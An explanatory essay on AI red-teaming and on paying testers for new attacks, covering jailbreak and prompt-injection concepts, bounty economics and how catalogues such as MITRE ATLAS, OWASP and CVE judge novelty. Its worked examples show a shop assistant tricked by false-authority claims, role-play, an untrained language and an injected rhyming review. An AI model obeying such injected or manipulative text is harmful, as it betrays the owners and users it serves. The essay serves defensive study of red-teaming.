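# Paying for new attacks in AI red-teaming: catalogued and uncatalogued failure modes

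## Red-teaming and the difference between known and unknown failures

In AI, red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) traces the name to military simulations, from which computer-security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins to networks. Most targets are language models, which produce text in response to text, or agents, which are programs built on such models that can also take actions such as reading mail, browsing websites and placing orders. Testers have to attack these systems because nobody can tell from a model's code or training data how it will respond to a given message, and any string of letters, numbers and symbols is a possible message.

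The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods, and expressly includes "unforeseen" behaviour. But according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no settled view of what an exercise should cover or how to structure and assess it. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online-safety regulator Ofcom, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark tests. A benchmark puts the same predetermined prompts to every model, whereas red-teamers change their prompts as the results come in. This lets them pursue a weakness once they see a sign of it, but it makes the results of two exercises hard to compare.

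### Who does the attacking

Developers' staff see a model first and can test versions that outsiders may never get access to, including early ones without safeguards. Hired outsiders bring knowledge that the staff lack. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, mention scientists who tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. The paper also lists law, medicine and regional politics as fields that call for experts. Companies that build products on another developer's model often do their own red-teaming, since they know their users and may not have seen the developer's full results.

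Members of the public take part through open contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a $300,000 prize fund for people who find ways to break models from leading AI companies. AI models also attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose, which the company keeps separate from its products so that malicious users can't exploit its skill at attacking. Sometimes people write a first set of prompts and a model produces many similar ones.

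The instructions testers receive matter as much as who the testers are. A targeted exercise tests for harms chosen in advance, such as content about eating disorders on a service for children. An open-ended exercise lets testers explore freely and is more likely to find a failure that nobody had thought to list.

### What happens to a finding

OpenAI asks its red-teamers to report each finding with the prompt, the output, the category of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level.

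Rehse and colleagues propose that separate validators check each reported failure. The validators would confirm that the input belongs to the setting in which people will use the system and that the output is unwanted, then judge how severe it is. Rehse and colleagues object to the common practice of letting red-teamers grade their own success. Whether an output is unwanted can depend on the setting, since an invented event is fine in a short story but a fault in political news. If no existing policy covers a finding, the developer must write one or change its view of how the model should behave.

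To fix a failure, the developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, rewrite its standing instructions, or hold back the release. The attacks can also serve as training data or as a repeatable test for later versions. For example, red-teamers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that converses aloud, sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI then built safeguards and a test that detects any departure from the preset voices. Such a test shows whether a known fault has returned, but not whether the model has others.

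A finding can stall anywhere along this path. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practice, describes companies that treat red-teaming as a final check on a finished product, when any repair means costly rework. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip the repair because they are rushing to launch, and that a firm is less likely to act on a flaw that takes more than 20 exchanges to bring out, because ordinary users do not behave like that. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that testers and the organisations they test should have duties to each other, as in conventional computer security, and that the organisations should protect good-faith testers from legal action and tell them what happens to their reports.

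### The basic terms

A failure mode is a kind of unwanted behaviour that a system can show, either unprompted or because someone induces it. For example, if an online shop's AI assistant is allowed to give discounts only to customers with a valid voucher, giving a discount without one is a failure mode. An attack vector is the route an attacker uses to cause the failure. In the shop, it might be the chat window, or the customer review box if the assistant reads reviews.

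A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse. For example, a tutoring model trained not to write pupils' essays might write one if a pupil presents the request as a scene in a play. A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model act against the instructions it should obey. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, as when a customer gets a shop's assistant to ignore its owner's rules and write limericks. In an indirect injection, someone hides the instruction in content that the model reads during a task, and the user is often the victim. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a harmless example, in which the injection makes the model respond in a different language from the one the user wanted. NIST attributes the vulnerability to models receiving data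 and instructions through the same channel. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in practice, since an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. The two counts can give very different figures. Suppose testers try to obtain an unauthorised discount on ten products, with twenty attempts on each, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over five products. The rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by products. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals met rather than successful attempts, despite the name, and that repetition alone can raise them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack with a 1% chance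 of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

Red-teaming does not have to produce a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a separate use, the "existence proof", in which a single example of unexpected behaviour is a valuable result. Even a carefully computed success rate does not show how many different ideas produced the successes.

### Four levels at which an attack can be new

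Suppose the shop's owner keeps a record of past attacks, with two entries. In one, a customer claims to be the shop's manager and asks for a discount. In the other, a customer asks for a series of small favours before asking for the discount.

A new customer claims to be the head of sales. This attack uses new wording but the same attack strategy, the idea that makes the attack work. The new wording has some practical importance, because a crude filter that looks for the word "manager" would miss it, but the owner learns almost nothing about the assistant beyond what the record already contained.

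Another customer claims to be the manager, then asks for small favours that lead up to the discount. Both strategies are already recorded, but the combination is not. It may deserve its own entry, because Ofcom warns that models which seem to withstand single techniques often fail when an attacker uses several together.

A third customer asks the assistant to play a generous shopkeeper in a story, and the assistant applies the shopkeeper's discount to the real basket. The strategy is new to the record, but it probably exploits a weakness that is already there. The assistant is trained both to do what customers ask and to keep to its owner's rules, and in the story, as with the false manager, it puts the customer's wishes first. NIST calls this weakness "competing objectives" and lists role-play as one of several ways to exploit it.

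Now a customer asks for a discount without any pretence, in a language that the assistant understands but that its rule-following training didn't include, and the assistant agrees. This is a new underlying weakness, which NIST calls "mismatched generalization", in which the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Training the assistant in English to put the voucher rule above any customer's wishes could block both the false manager and the generous shopkeeper but still leave this gap open.

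Repairing one weakness may thus block several strategies, and each strategy can be worded in more ways than anyone could list. A red team that counts wordings can therefore report many attacks that are largely the same, a danger Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The borders between the levels are partly a matter of judgement. The false manager and the generous shopkeeper are both pretences, so a coarse record would group them together and count the shopkeeper story as a new wording rather than a new strategy. The vector can also vary separately, as when a customer makes the same false manager's claim in a product review.

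### What "uncatalogued" means

An attack or failure mode is new only relative to some record. The shop's owner would log the story as a new strategy, although role-play has been in NIST's public taxonomy since March 2025. Records also change. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories to a list the company first published in April 2025. One of them covers agents that reveal how they are built, which counted as an uncatalogued failure under the first edition. Several such catalogues exist, and they divide the subject differently.

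A failure that is missing from a record may also be one that nobody knows about. Perhaps the shop's assistant gives a discount to anyone who writes in verse, and no customer has tried. Rehse and colleagues hold that testing can never completely rule out unwanted behaviour because there are so many possible inputs. NIST cites a theoretical argument that, as long as a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger the behaviour, so training that makes it rarer without removing it still leaves a failure to find.

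A failure may also be known privately. A customer who has discovered the story trick may tell two friends and no one else. Developers can also know of failures that the public does not. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company's automated attacker, tested against an agent that operates a web browser, found strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red-teaming nor in outside reports. There can be a good reason for secrecy, since publicizing a little-known technique may help people who would misuse it. An outsider cannot distinguish a privately known failure from one that nobody knows, and rewarding either adds the same entry to the record, but a reward for a privately known failure pays for the disclosure of something already discovered.

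A known failure can also remain unfixed. In a real case similar to the shop, OpenAI's automated attacker got an AI agent running a vending machine at the company's office to cut its prices. OpenAI disclosed the flaw, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published its account in July 2026. Such a failure can do as much harm as an unknown one, but a scheme that pays only for novelty pays nothing to people who report it again or fix it.

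### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and adversarial training

A static attack is written in advance and not changed in response to the target. The shop's owner could keep a list of 500 messages that ask for discounts under various pretences and send the same list to every new version of the assistant. Static attacks are easy to repeat and allow a fair comparison between versions, so benchmarks rely on them. They also become less useful over time, because a developer can train a model on the list or on similar messages. A good score may then be weak evidence of how the model handles other messages.

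An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to suit the defence or the target's responses. A person does this by reading a refusal and trying something else. The automated attacker that OpenAI built for its browser agent does it in simulation. It proposes an injection, receives a trace of how the agent would reason and act in response, and revises the injection, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends contests between human attackers because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and observes that many defences look strong until someone tries an unforeseen type of attack.

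Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the method behind GPT-Red, an attacking model is rewarded for each valid failure it causes, while the defending models are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their assigned task. They must also complete the task because a model that refused everything would be hard to attack but useless. In training, the shop's assistant would see many people falsely claiming to be managers, as well as customers with genuine vouchers whom it must still serve. It might learn to distrust one form of words, to distrust unproven claims of authority in general, or to keep to the voucher rule whatever a customer says. These lessons would protect it against very different ranges of new attacks.

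## Why paying for the first discovery could speed up safety work

Developers build defences from attacks that people or programs have already found, so it matters how widely the attackers search. In the economics dissertation *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that human testers who work at the same time without coordination start from attacks they know, converge on the most obvious weaknesses and leave large areas untried. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) write that even expert teams do this, though their own experiments used members of an online panel. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied a tool in which AI suggests changes to testers' prompts, and several participants found the suggestions most useful when they had been repeating themselves.

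A second report of an attack has some value because it confirms that the attack works for someone else, but the developer learns less from each further repeat. If pay does not fall along with that value, testers do best to keep using whatever works. If testers are paid only for failures missing from the record, then once somebody has reported an attack, the others can earn nothing from it and have a reason to look elsewhere. Nobody has to assign them areas to search, which is an advantage because an organiser who could list all the unexplored areas would already know much of what the testers are supposed to find out.

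### The 2024 proposal

Rehse and colleagues proposed a payment of this kind in April 2024, soon after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. The act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but left the details to later codes and standards. As economists, they treat red-teaming as a way of producing information and ask which rules would make it efficient. Their formula for a tester's pay is

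pay = g(harm, novelty)

where g is a function that rises with both quantities. Harm is the severity of the unwanted behaviour. Novelty can belong to the input or to the behaviour, so the online shop's owner could reward either a new trick for obtaining discounts or a new kind of misconduct, such as revealing another customer's address. The proposal leaves the exact form of g open, including how far novelty can make up for mild harm.

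The developer supplies the model and commissions an organiser, who recruits the testers and validators and runs the platform on which they use the model. The validators rate the severity of each failure, and their rating determines the harm part of the payment. Rehse and colleagues want the organiser, testers and validators to be independent of the developer, because a developer that chooses both the incentives and the findings to publish can pick those that make its model look good.

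They suggest that the developer should nevertheless pay for the exercise, as companies pay outside firms to audit their accounts. Because testers earn money for each failure, a model with fewer failures costs less to test, so developers gain by looking for faults themselves first. Public funding could cover this cost for start-ups. A possible weakness, as with auditing, is that an organiser that depends on developers for future business has a reason to go easy on them.

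### A worked example

Suppose the shop's owner hires ten testers and gives each of them one attempt. Claiming to be the manager, an attack already in the owner's record, works 80% of the time. There are ten unexplored areas, such as requests in verse or in a rare language, and an attempt in any of them has a 10% chance of revealing a new failure.

If the owner pays $100 for any success, a tester earns an average of $80 from trying the familiar attack and $10 from trying an unexplored area, so all ten testers try the familiar attack. The owner pays about $800 for eight reports of the same failure, which was already on record.

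If the owner pays $100 only for unrecorded failures, testers earn nothing for repeating the familiar attack. They spread over the ten areas instead and find one new failure on average (10 × 0.1), for which the owner pays $100. The chance that all ten testers find nothing new is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The calculation so far leaves out what each attempt costs the testers. If an attempt takes $15 worth of a tester's time, exploring earns $10 on average, a net loss of $5, so nobody explores. Exploring is profitable on average only if 0.1 × P is more than $15, so the prize P must exceed $150. Even then, nine in ten testers win nothing, and people who dislike that risk will want a larger prize.

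The threshold for the prize is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If repairs reduced the chance of finding a new failure from 10% to 1%, the prize would have to exceed $1,500. The prize at which testers start to find new failures is therefore a rough measure of how hard the system is to break. Rehse and colleagues think red-teaming should aim to measure this difficulty, possibly by the money spent.

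The owner may also want to pay for repeats. If a repeat pays R and a new failure pays N, testers prefer exploring only if 0.1 × N is more than 0.8 × R, so a new failure must pay more than eight times as much as a repeat. A small novelty bonus on top of the ordinary reward would not change what testers prefer.

To spread testers out, the owner also needs a record that already contains the familiar attacks and that testers can see as it grows. Suppose the false-manager attack is not yet in the record, attempts are free again, and all ten testers act at once, with $100 for the first to report each failure. If nine of them try the false-manager attack, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and each has about a one-in-nine chance of the prize, worth about $11 on average. Trying an unexplored area is still worth only $10, so nine of the ten testers would choose the same attack even though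 the owner pays only for novelty. If they took turns and could see each new entry, they would stop trying that attack after the first success.

### Credit for priority in science

Scientists have long worked under a similar rule, known as the "priority rule". The first scientist to make a discovery receives the credit, and those who come second receive little or none. The reward is mainly prestige, which then brings money. According to *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017), the sociologist Robert Merton was probably the first to document the rule's central role, in 1957.

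Economists see the priority rule as a way to get scientists to disclose their discoveries. Scientists can no longer sell a finding once they have published it, because anyone can use it, but credit for being first gives them a reason to publish. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) examines how rewards for priority fit with the norm of disclosure, and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) call the rule an incentive scheme for disclosure. A novelty prize gives the same incentive to someone who privately knows how to make an AI system fail, because they can earn the prize only by reporting the failure.

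Philosophers have also argued that competition for credit can improve how scientists divide their work. Suppose there are two ways to develop a vaccine, one more promising than the other. Scientists who cared only about finding the truth would all choose the more promising one, but the community does better if some try the other in case the first fails. Philip Kitcher's solution, as Romero explains it, is that scientists also want credit. When a programme becomes crowded, each member can expect a smaller share, so some move to the less popular one. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that rewarding only the first to succeed is especially good at dividing labour efficiently when any later success adds little benefit to society. Red-teaming often comes close to meeting this condition, because a developer with one working example of a failure has less need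 of a second.

Weisberg and Muldoon, however, found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models led to qualitatively different behaviour, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that such models idealise how scientists receive credit. The models also concern the choice between existing research programmes, whereas red-teamers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

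Other models support unequal rewards. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, by Kleinberg and Oren, shows that a community can become more productive when some questions bring more credit than they seem to deserve. This resembles the example above, in which a new failure had to earn more than eight times as much as a repeat. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) extended the model to researchers who dislike the risk that a rival will get there first. In the worst case, identical researchers who choose their own questions achieve more than two-thirds of the best possible total if they dislike that risk, and half if they don't. These mathematical results about imagined researchers show that unequal rewards can work, but not that they do in practice.

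### Objections and replies

A prize for the first report gives rivals a reason to hide promising leads from one another. This could hinder red-teaming, where an attack that combines two ideas may succeed when neither works alone. Strevens himself argues that scientists should be willing to accept a contract obliging everyone to share, but that an individual who wants as much credit as possible does not gain by sharing. Remco Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) responds with a game-theoretic model in which credit for priority is enough to make sharing rational, even if nobody enforces it. An organiser could apply this by paying for partial findings as soon as testers submit them, and decide separately whether to publish them.

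Racing can also make people careless, and evidence from science suggests that the pressure to come first is real. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes an analysis by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of more than 1,600 races to work out protein structures. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) concludes that these contests are not winner-take-all. A bounty that pays nothing for second place is harsher and may encourage more haste.

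One remedy is to pay only after validators have confirmed a failure. The organiser could also let testers claim priority with a short first report and give them a fixed time to complete it. A red team could also keep some salaried testers who don't compete to be first and assign them areas to work through, though this would require some central direction. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes similar federally funded groups that aim to cover a wide range of protein structures and care less than university labs about being first. These groups account for about 20% of the structures in the brief's sample.

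Refusing to pay for duplicates seems unfair to a tester who did the same work but reported it an hour later. It can also deprive the developer of information. Patrick Levermore, in a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, points out that how often each kind of submission arrives can show a developer which attack vectors people find easiest to use. Rerunning a known attack shows how reliably it works, but not how many people would think of it. The organiser could therefore pay a small amount for repeats. In the shop example, with a $160 prize for new failures, exploring would still be the better choice if repeats paid less than $20. A flat fee for testers' time would compensate those who come second without changing which attack pays best.

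Romero objects that if only new findings bring credit, few scientists will repeat old experiments to see whether the results hold. A false finding contributes nothing, however early it came. He cites a project in which only about 39% of published psychology findings replicated, and Amgen's attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, which succeeded for 11%. But retesting an AI system is much cheaper than repeating a cancer study, and in the 2024 proposal the people who confirm failures are separate from those who compete to find them.

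A cheap check can miss a real failure. If the failure occurs in one attempt out of 20, a validator who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of missing it. A later version of the model may also behave differently, so the organiser has to keep paying for checks on old failures, which a prize for new failures alone does not fund.

Finally, testers may collect harmless oddities because they are easier to find than serious failures. Rehse and colleagues include harm in the payment for this reason, but how it is combined with novelty matters. If pay depends on the product of harm and novelty scores between 0 and 1, a trivial but entirely new failure (harm 0.2, novelty 1) would earn the same as a severe failure with a modest new twist (harm 0.8, novelty 0.25). Walter recommends paying nothing for findings below a minimum level of harm, based on an experiment in which paying people for novelty lowered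 their overall results. However, this minimum could wrongly exclude a failure whose consequences nobody yet understands, because validators may underrate its harm.

### The case for and against AI safety bounties

The Rethink Priorities report considers bounties more broadly, as prizes for outsiders who find safety problems in powerful AI systems. Levermore expects bounties to produce only a few new insights. He sees more value in finding talented testers and in striking examples that could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Outsiders may also approach a system differently from staff and have fewer conflicts of interest.

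His main evidence from AI gives little reason to expect a prize to produce novelty. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT, with novelty among the judging criteria. It attracted 1,500 entries, but one researcher felt that none of them gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable update. The entries added examples within known classes of problem but identified no new failure modes. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples pointing to one specific issue. The prize money was also too low to cover even the $15 attempt in the shop example, since twenty prizes of $500 in credits come to less than $7 per entry.

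Conventional software's "bug bounties", which reward people who report security flaws, are more encouraging. Companies paid about $57 million in 2021 through one bounty platform, HackerOne. Fewer than 1% of its registered accounts had ever earned a cash prize, and users said in surveys that learning new skills motivated them more than money. A calculation based only on prizes may therefore underestimate how many people will explore, especially if the organiser offers feedback, public rankings or a route to a job.

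Levermore warns that bounties take staff time from other safety work and that private contests could withhold informative examples from the public. As AI systems become more capable, testers could also cause serious harm during an attempt or leak sensitive details. He concludes that bounties are worth trying but is unsure whether they will continue to do more good than harm, so he recommends a safety review every year.

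Levermore outlines three programmes. In the one he prefers, an independent body defines dangerous capabilities and pays members of the public who demonstrate any that professional auditors have not found. This would cost about $500,000 and take four months of staff time. Another, a contest judged by a developer's own panel, would cost about $50,000 in prizes. In the third, about 20 vetted people would test unreleased systems for a week, at a cost of roughly $260,000.

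According to prize organisers, precise criteria attract more skilled people than subjective ones. This is a problem for a novelty prize, because nobody can precisely describe an unforeseen failure. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI, suggested that testers first propose a class of failure they believe they can demonstrate, and that the organiser name a price before they do the work. Testers would still risk finding nothing, but they would no longer risk a judge dismissing what they found.

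### What has to happen after a discovery

New reports speed up safety work only if the people who maintain the system have enough detail to reproduce the failure and a reason to repair it. They may lack that reason. In ZEW's *Safe Generative AI*, Dominik Rehse describes a market failure in which developers earn revenue from more capable models but do not bear the costs of the risks to society. He and his colleagues propose that the EU create explicit economic incentives for safer models. Without such an incentive, or a legal duty, a developer could pay for a report and leave the failure in place.

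AI failures are also harder to repair than conventional software bugs. A programmer can often patch a bug soon after learning of it, but Levermore expects many AI problems to wait for a future version of the model. Suppose a developer can repair four failures a month and already receives six reports. If a novelty prize raises the number of reports to twelve, the developer still repairs four, and the backlog grows by eight a month instead of two. The extra reports help only by giving the developer more serious failures to choose from, so the gain depends on validators ranking them well.

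A single discovery can be worth far more than one repair if it leads the developer to look for related faults. Rethink Priorities cites a hacking contest for Google's Chrome browser in which one entrant's exploit prompted a full review of the component involved and the discovery of several more vulnerabilities. A developer who only blocks the reported input misses related faults and may pay the next tester for a slightly different version of the same attack.

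## How a shared catalogue decides what counts as new

When testers are paid only for new failures, who gets paid depends largely on which record of known failures the organiser checks. The online shop's owner can use a private list, but an organiser who wants to reward findings that are new to the whole field has to check public catalogues. Most of these exist for other purposes, such as helping companies plan their defences or keeping a history of harm. Depending on the catalogue, an entry may be a technique, a broad risk, a flaw in one product, a harmful event or a single piece of text.

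### Lists of techniques and risks

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting access to a model or extracting data. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving that aim, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. An entry has a number, a description and a link to any broader technique it belongs to. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, reproduces an entry on physical objects that confuse a model's sensors, such as patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts.

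The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 112 entries in September 2025 (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 140 two months later (84 and 56). The security-training company EC-Council gives the largest figure, 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques, and separately counts 57 case studies. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that somebody has made the technique work in research, so a technique can enter ATLAS before any criminal has used it.

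Outsiders can propose techniques, defences and case studies for MITRE ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has made proposals easier to submit and now issues a new edition every month. MITRE's latest project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

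The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a much coarser list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Hundreds of experts worked on the August edition (OWASP, 2026), which maps its risks to entries in ATLAS. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences. OWASP welcomes suggestions from any expert, but the list has only ten places, so a new risk can get its own heading only if another loses one.

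### Records of flaws, incidents and attacks

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a unique number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. It issued 48,171 numbers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Maugeri used a group of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 and find the entries that concern AI, in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025). Testers cannot add entries themselves. According to the CVE Program, only authorised organisations can assign numbers, and many of these are the companies that supply the software.

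A record in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions, rates the severity at 6.4 out of 10 and credits the person who reported the flaw through a bug bounty.

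Many AI failures do not qualify for a CVE number. The CVE programme's policy, as NVIDIA summarises it, requires a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the software around a model. The programme's AI working group took a similar view, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), and drafted guidance on when an AI flaw should get a number. The security company Zafran reports that the group's early position was that a prompt injection generally does not qualify if it only evades detection, but can if it exposes personal data. OpenAI assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but generally not to problems on its own servers, so even a famous jailbreak of a model hosted there may have no CVE number. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project, covers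 ethical and performance failures as well as security flaws.

The AI Incident Database records incidents, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) define in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* as alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system played an important part. Each entry has a date and a description of about 500 characters, and identifies, where possible, who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Editors attach the news stories, court filings or other reports that document the event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. The number of reports had reached 6,173 by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The public can submit reports, and the editors decide which ones describe a new incident.

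Attack datasets are the most detailed kind of catalogue. StrongREJECT contains 313 harmful requests, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used them to test whether an attack could get models to comply. HarmBench and JailbreakBench also supply harmful requests, and JailbreakBench collects prompts that researchers have used as attacks. An attack prompt shows how to get what a request asks for. The difference matters for novelty because a tester could use a new strategy to obtain something already on the list of requests.

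### One submission against three records

Suppose a tester posts a review of a teapot on a shop's website. The review is a nursery rhyme that tells the shop's AI assistant to end every answer with the word "pineapple". The assistant reads the reviews and starts saying "pineapple" to customers. The tester submits this as a new failure.

Suppose a tester submits an injection written as a rhyme about a teapot, containing the word "pineapple". The organiser first compares it word for word with a dataset of 500 earlier injections. None of them is a rhyme about a teapot, so the submission counts as new. By the same standard, the tester could change "pineapple" to "mango" and submit it as another new failure.

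Under a technique taxonomy, however, the attack is old, because ATLAS already covers indirect prompt injection. The tester could argue that verse deserves its own sub-technique. To check, the organiser could put the same instruction in a plain review. The tester has a case if the assistant ignores the plain version and repeatedly obeys the rhyming one, because the verse is then helping the attack to work, but not if it obeys both, since the attack then works without the verse.

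The rhyme falls under prompt injection, the first heading in OWASP's list. Under that list, neither the rhyme nor any future prompt injection submission counts as new.

The choice of record also changes how much the owner pays. Suppose testers submit 60 successful injections, all worded differently, that use 12 strategies, three of which are missing from ATLAS. At $100 for each new entry, the owner pays $6,000 with the dataset as the record, $300 with ATLAS and nothing with OWASP's list. Using the dataset rewards testers for rephrasing what already works, while using OWASP's list gives them no reason to try. A technique taxonomy comes closest to rewarding new strategies, but its headings are too broad to distinguish some of them, and someone has to judge the borderline cases. A scale with several steps can give a variation some credit without treating it as a discovery. OpenAI's 2025 contest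 used such a scale, which ran from duplicates to whole new classes of vulnerability.

An organiser who uses ATLAS should also name the edition. With monthly releases, a strategy that was missing when a tester began work may be listed by the time they submit it. Entries can also change when nobody has found a new attack. If the maintainers split one technique into four, for example, the catalogue grows by three entries.

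The pineapple rhyme would also be missing from the AI Incident Database, because it harmed nobody. The editors would have rejected it even if a hundred people had done the same thing before. An attack's absence from a catalogue is evidence that it is new only if the catalogue would have accepted an earlier case.

### When two reports count as one

The AI Incident Database has the most explicit rules on duplicates. A second report about the same event goes into the existing entry, even if it adds victims or describes a lawsuit. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The database adds the official notice to the original incident.

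A separate event can still be a "variant" of a recorded one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If someone posing as a manager cheats the shop's AI assistant out of $500 in March, and someone else does the same in April, the April fraud is a variant. If the same trick works on a different shop's assistant, the change of system points to a new incident. An incident can therefore be new to this database even when the attack is old.

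CVE numbers belong to products, so one attack strategy could produce several numbers if it exposed separate flaws in several companies' software. The programme is mainly concerned with the opposite problem, in which two organisations number the same flaw. In a trial that the CVE Board describes, a numbering authority can "claim dibs" on a flaw to show that it intends to assign a number.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets further rules for AI companies, whose models can find software flaws faster than the existing process can handle them. The companies must check for duplicates before they assign a number. If the supplier of the faulty product is a numbering authority, the AI company must let the supplier assign the number. Other suppliers can choose who assigns it, and the AI company may do so if nobody else has after 72 hours. Under these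 rules, whoever finds a flaw does not necessarily assign its number.

Handling duplicates takes time even when the rules are clear. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July on flaws found with AI complained of repeated reports, false alarms and invented details. Ken Williams of Broadcom described organisations that find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. The forum was about conventional software, but a red-teaming bounty could face the same problem on a larger scale if many testers use similar AI models to look for ideas.

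### What a catalogue does to testers

A catalogue saves testers from repeating work if they can find the relevant entry. Before creating an incident, editors of the AI Incident Database have to search for the system's name, the location and distinctive phrases from the report. A tester can make a similar check in a few minutes and drop a known idea before spending days on it. Shared names help because two people who call the same trick "role-play" and "persona attack" may never find each other's reports. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, has found that without a shared vocabulary people often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

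Each new entry also makes the next reward harder to earn. This favours people who know the catalogue well over newcomers, who will often rediscover something already listed and receive nothing for it.

Testers may also start to look only for what the catalogue already lists. Security teams use OWASP's ten risks as a checklist for red-teaming, according to Real Python. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a catalogue of general types of software weakness, has an entry on language-model prompts that recommends using known prompt-injection techniques and adjusting them to the system under test. This is sensible advice for checking whether a product has a familiar weakness, but testers who follow it to look for new weaknesses will mostly find variations on old attacks.

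A completed checklist can also give false comfort. MITRE's research centre lists a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon beside a post by Sundar (2026). The case study uses ATT&CK, the older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks on which MITRE modelled ATLAS, and shows how high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in coverage of the different ways to carry out each one. In the shop, a tester who tries one hidden instruction in one review can tick "indirect prompt injection" without having tested instructions in product photographs.

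The order of a list can also direct attention. OWASP has again ranked prompt injection first, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. Someone who set priorities by counting incidents would probably give it less attention. Neither approach is clearly right, because incident records omit attacks that only researchers have tried and attacks that nobody noticed.

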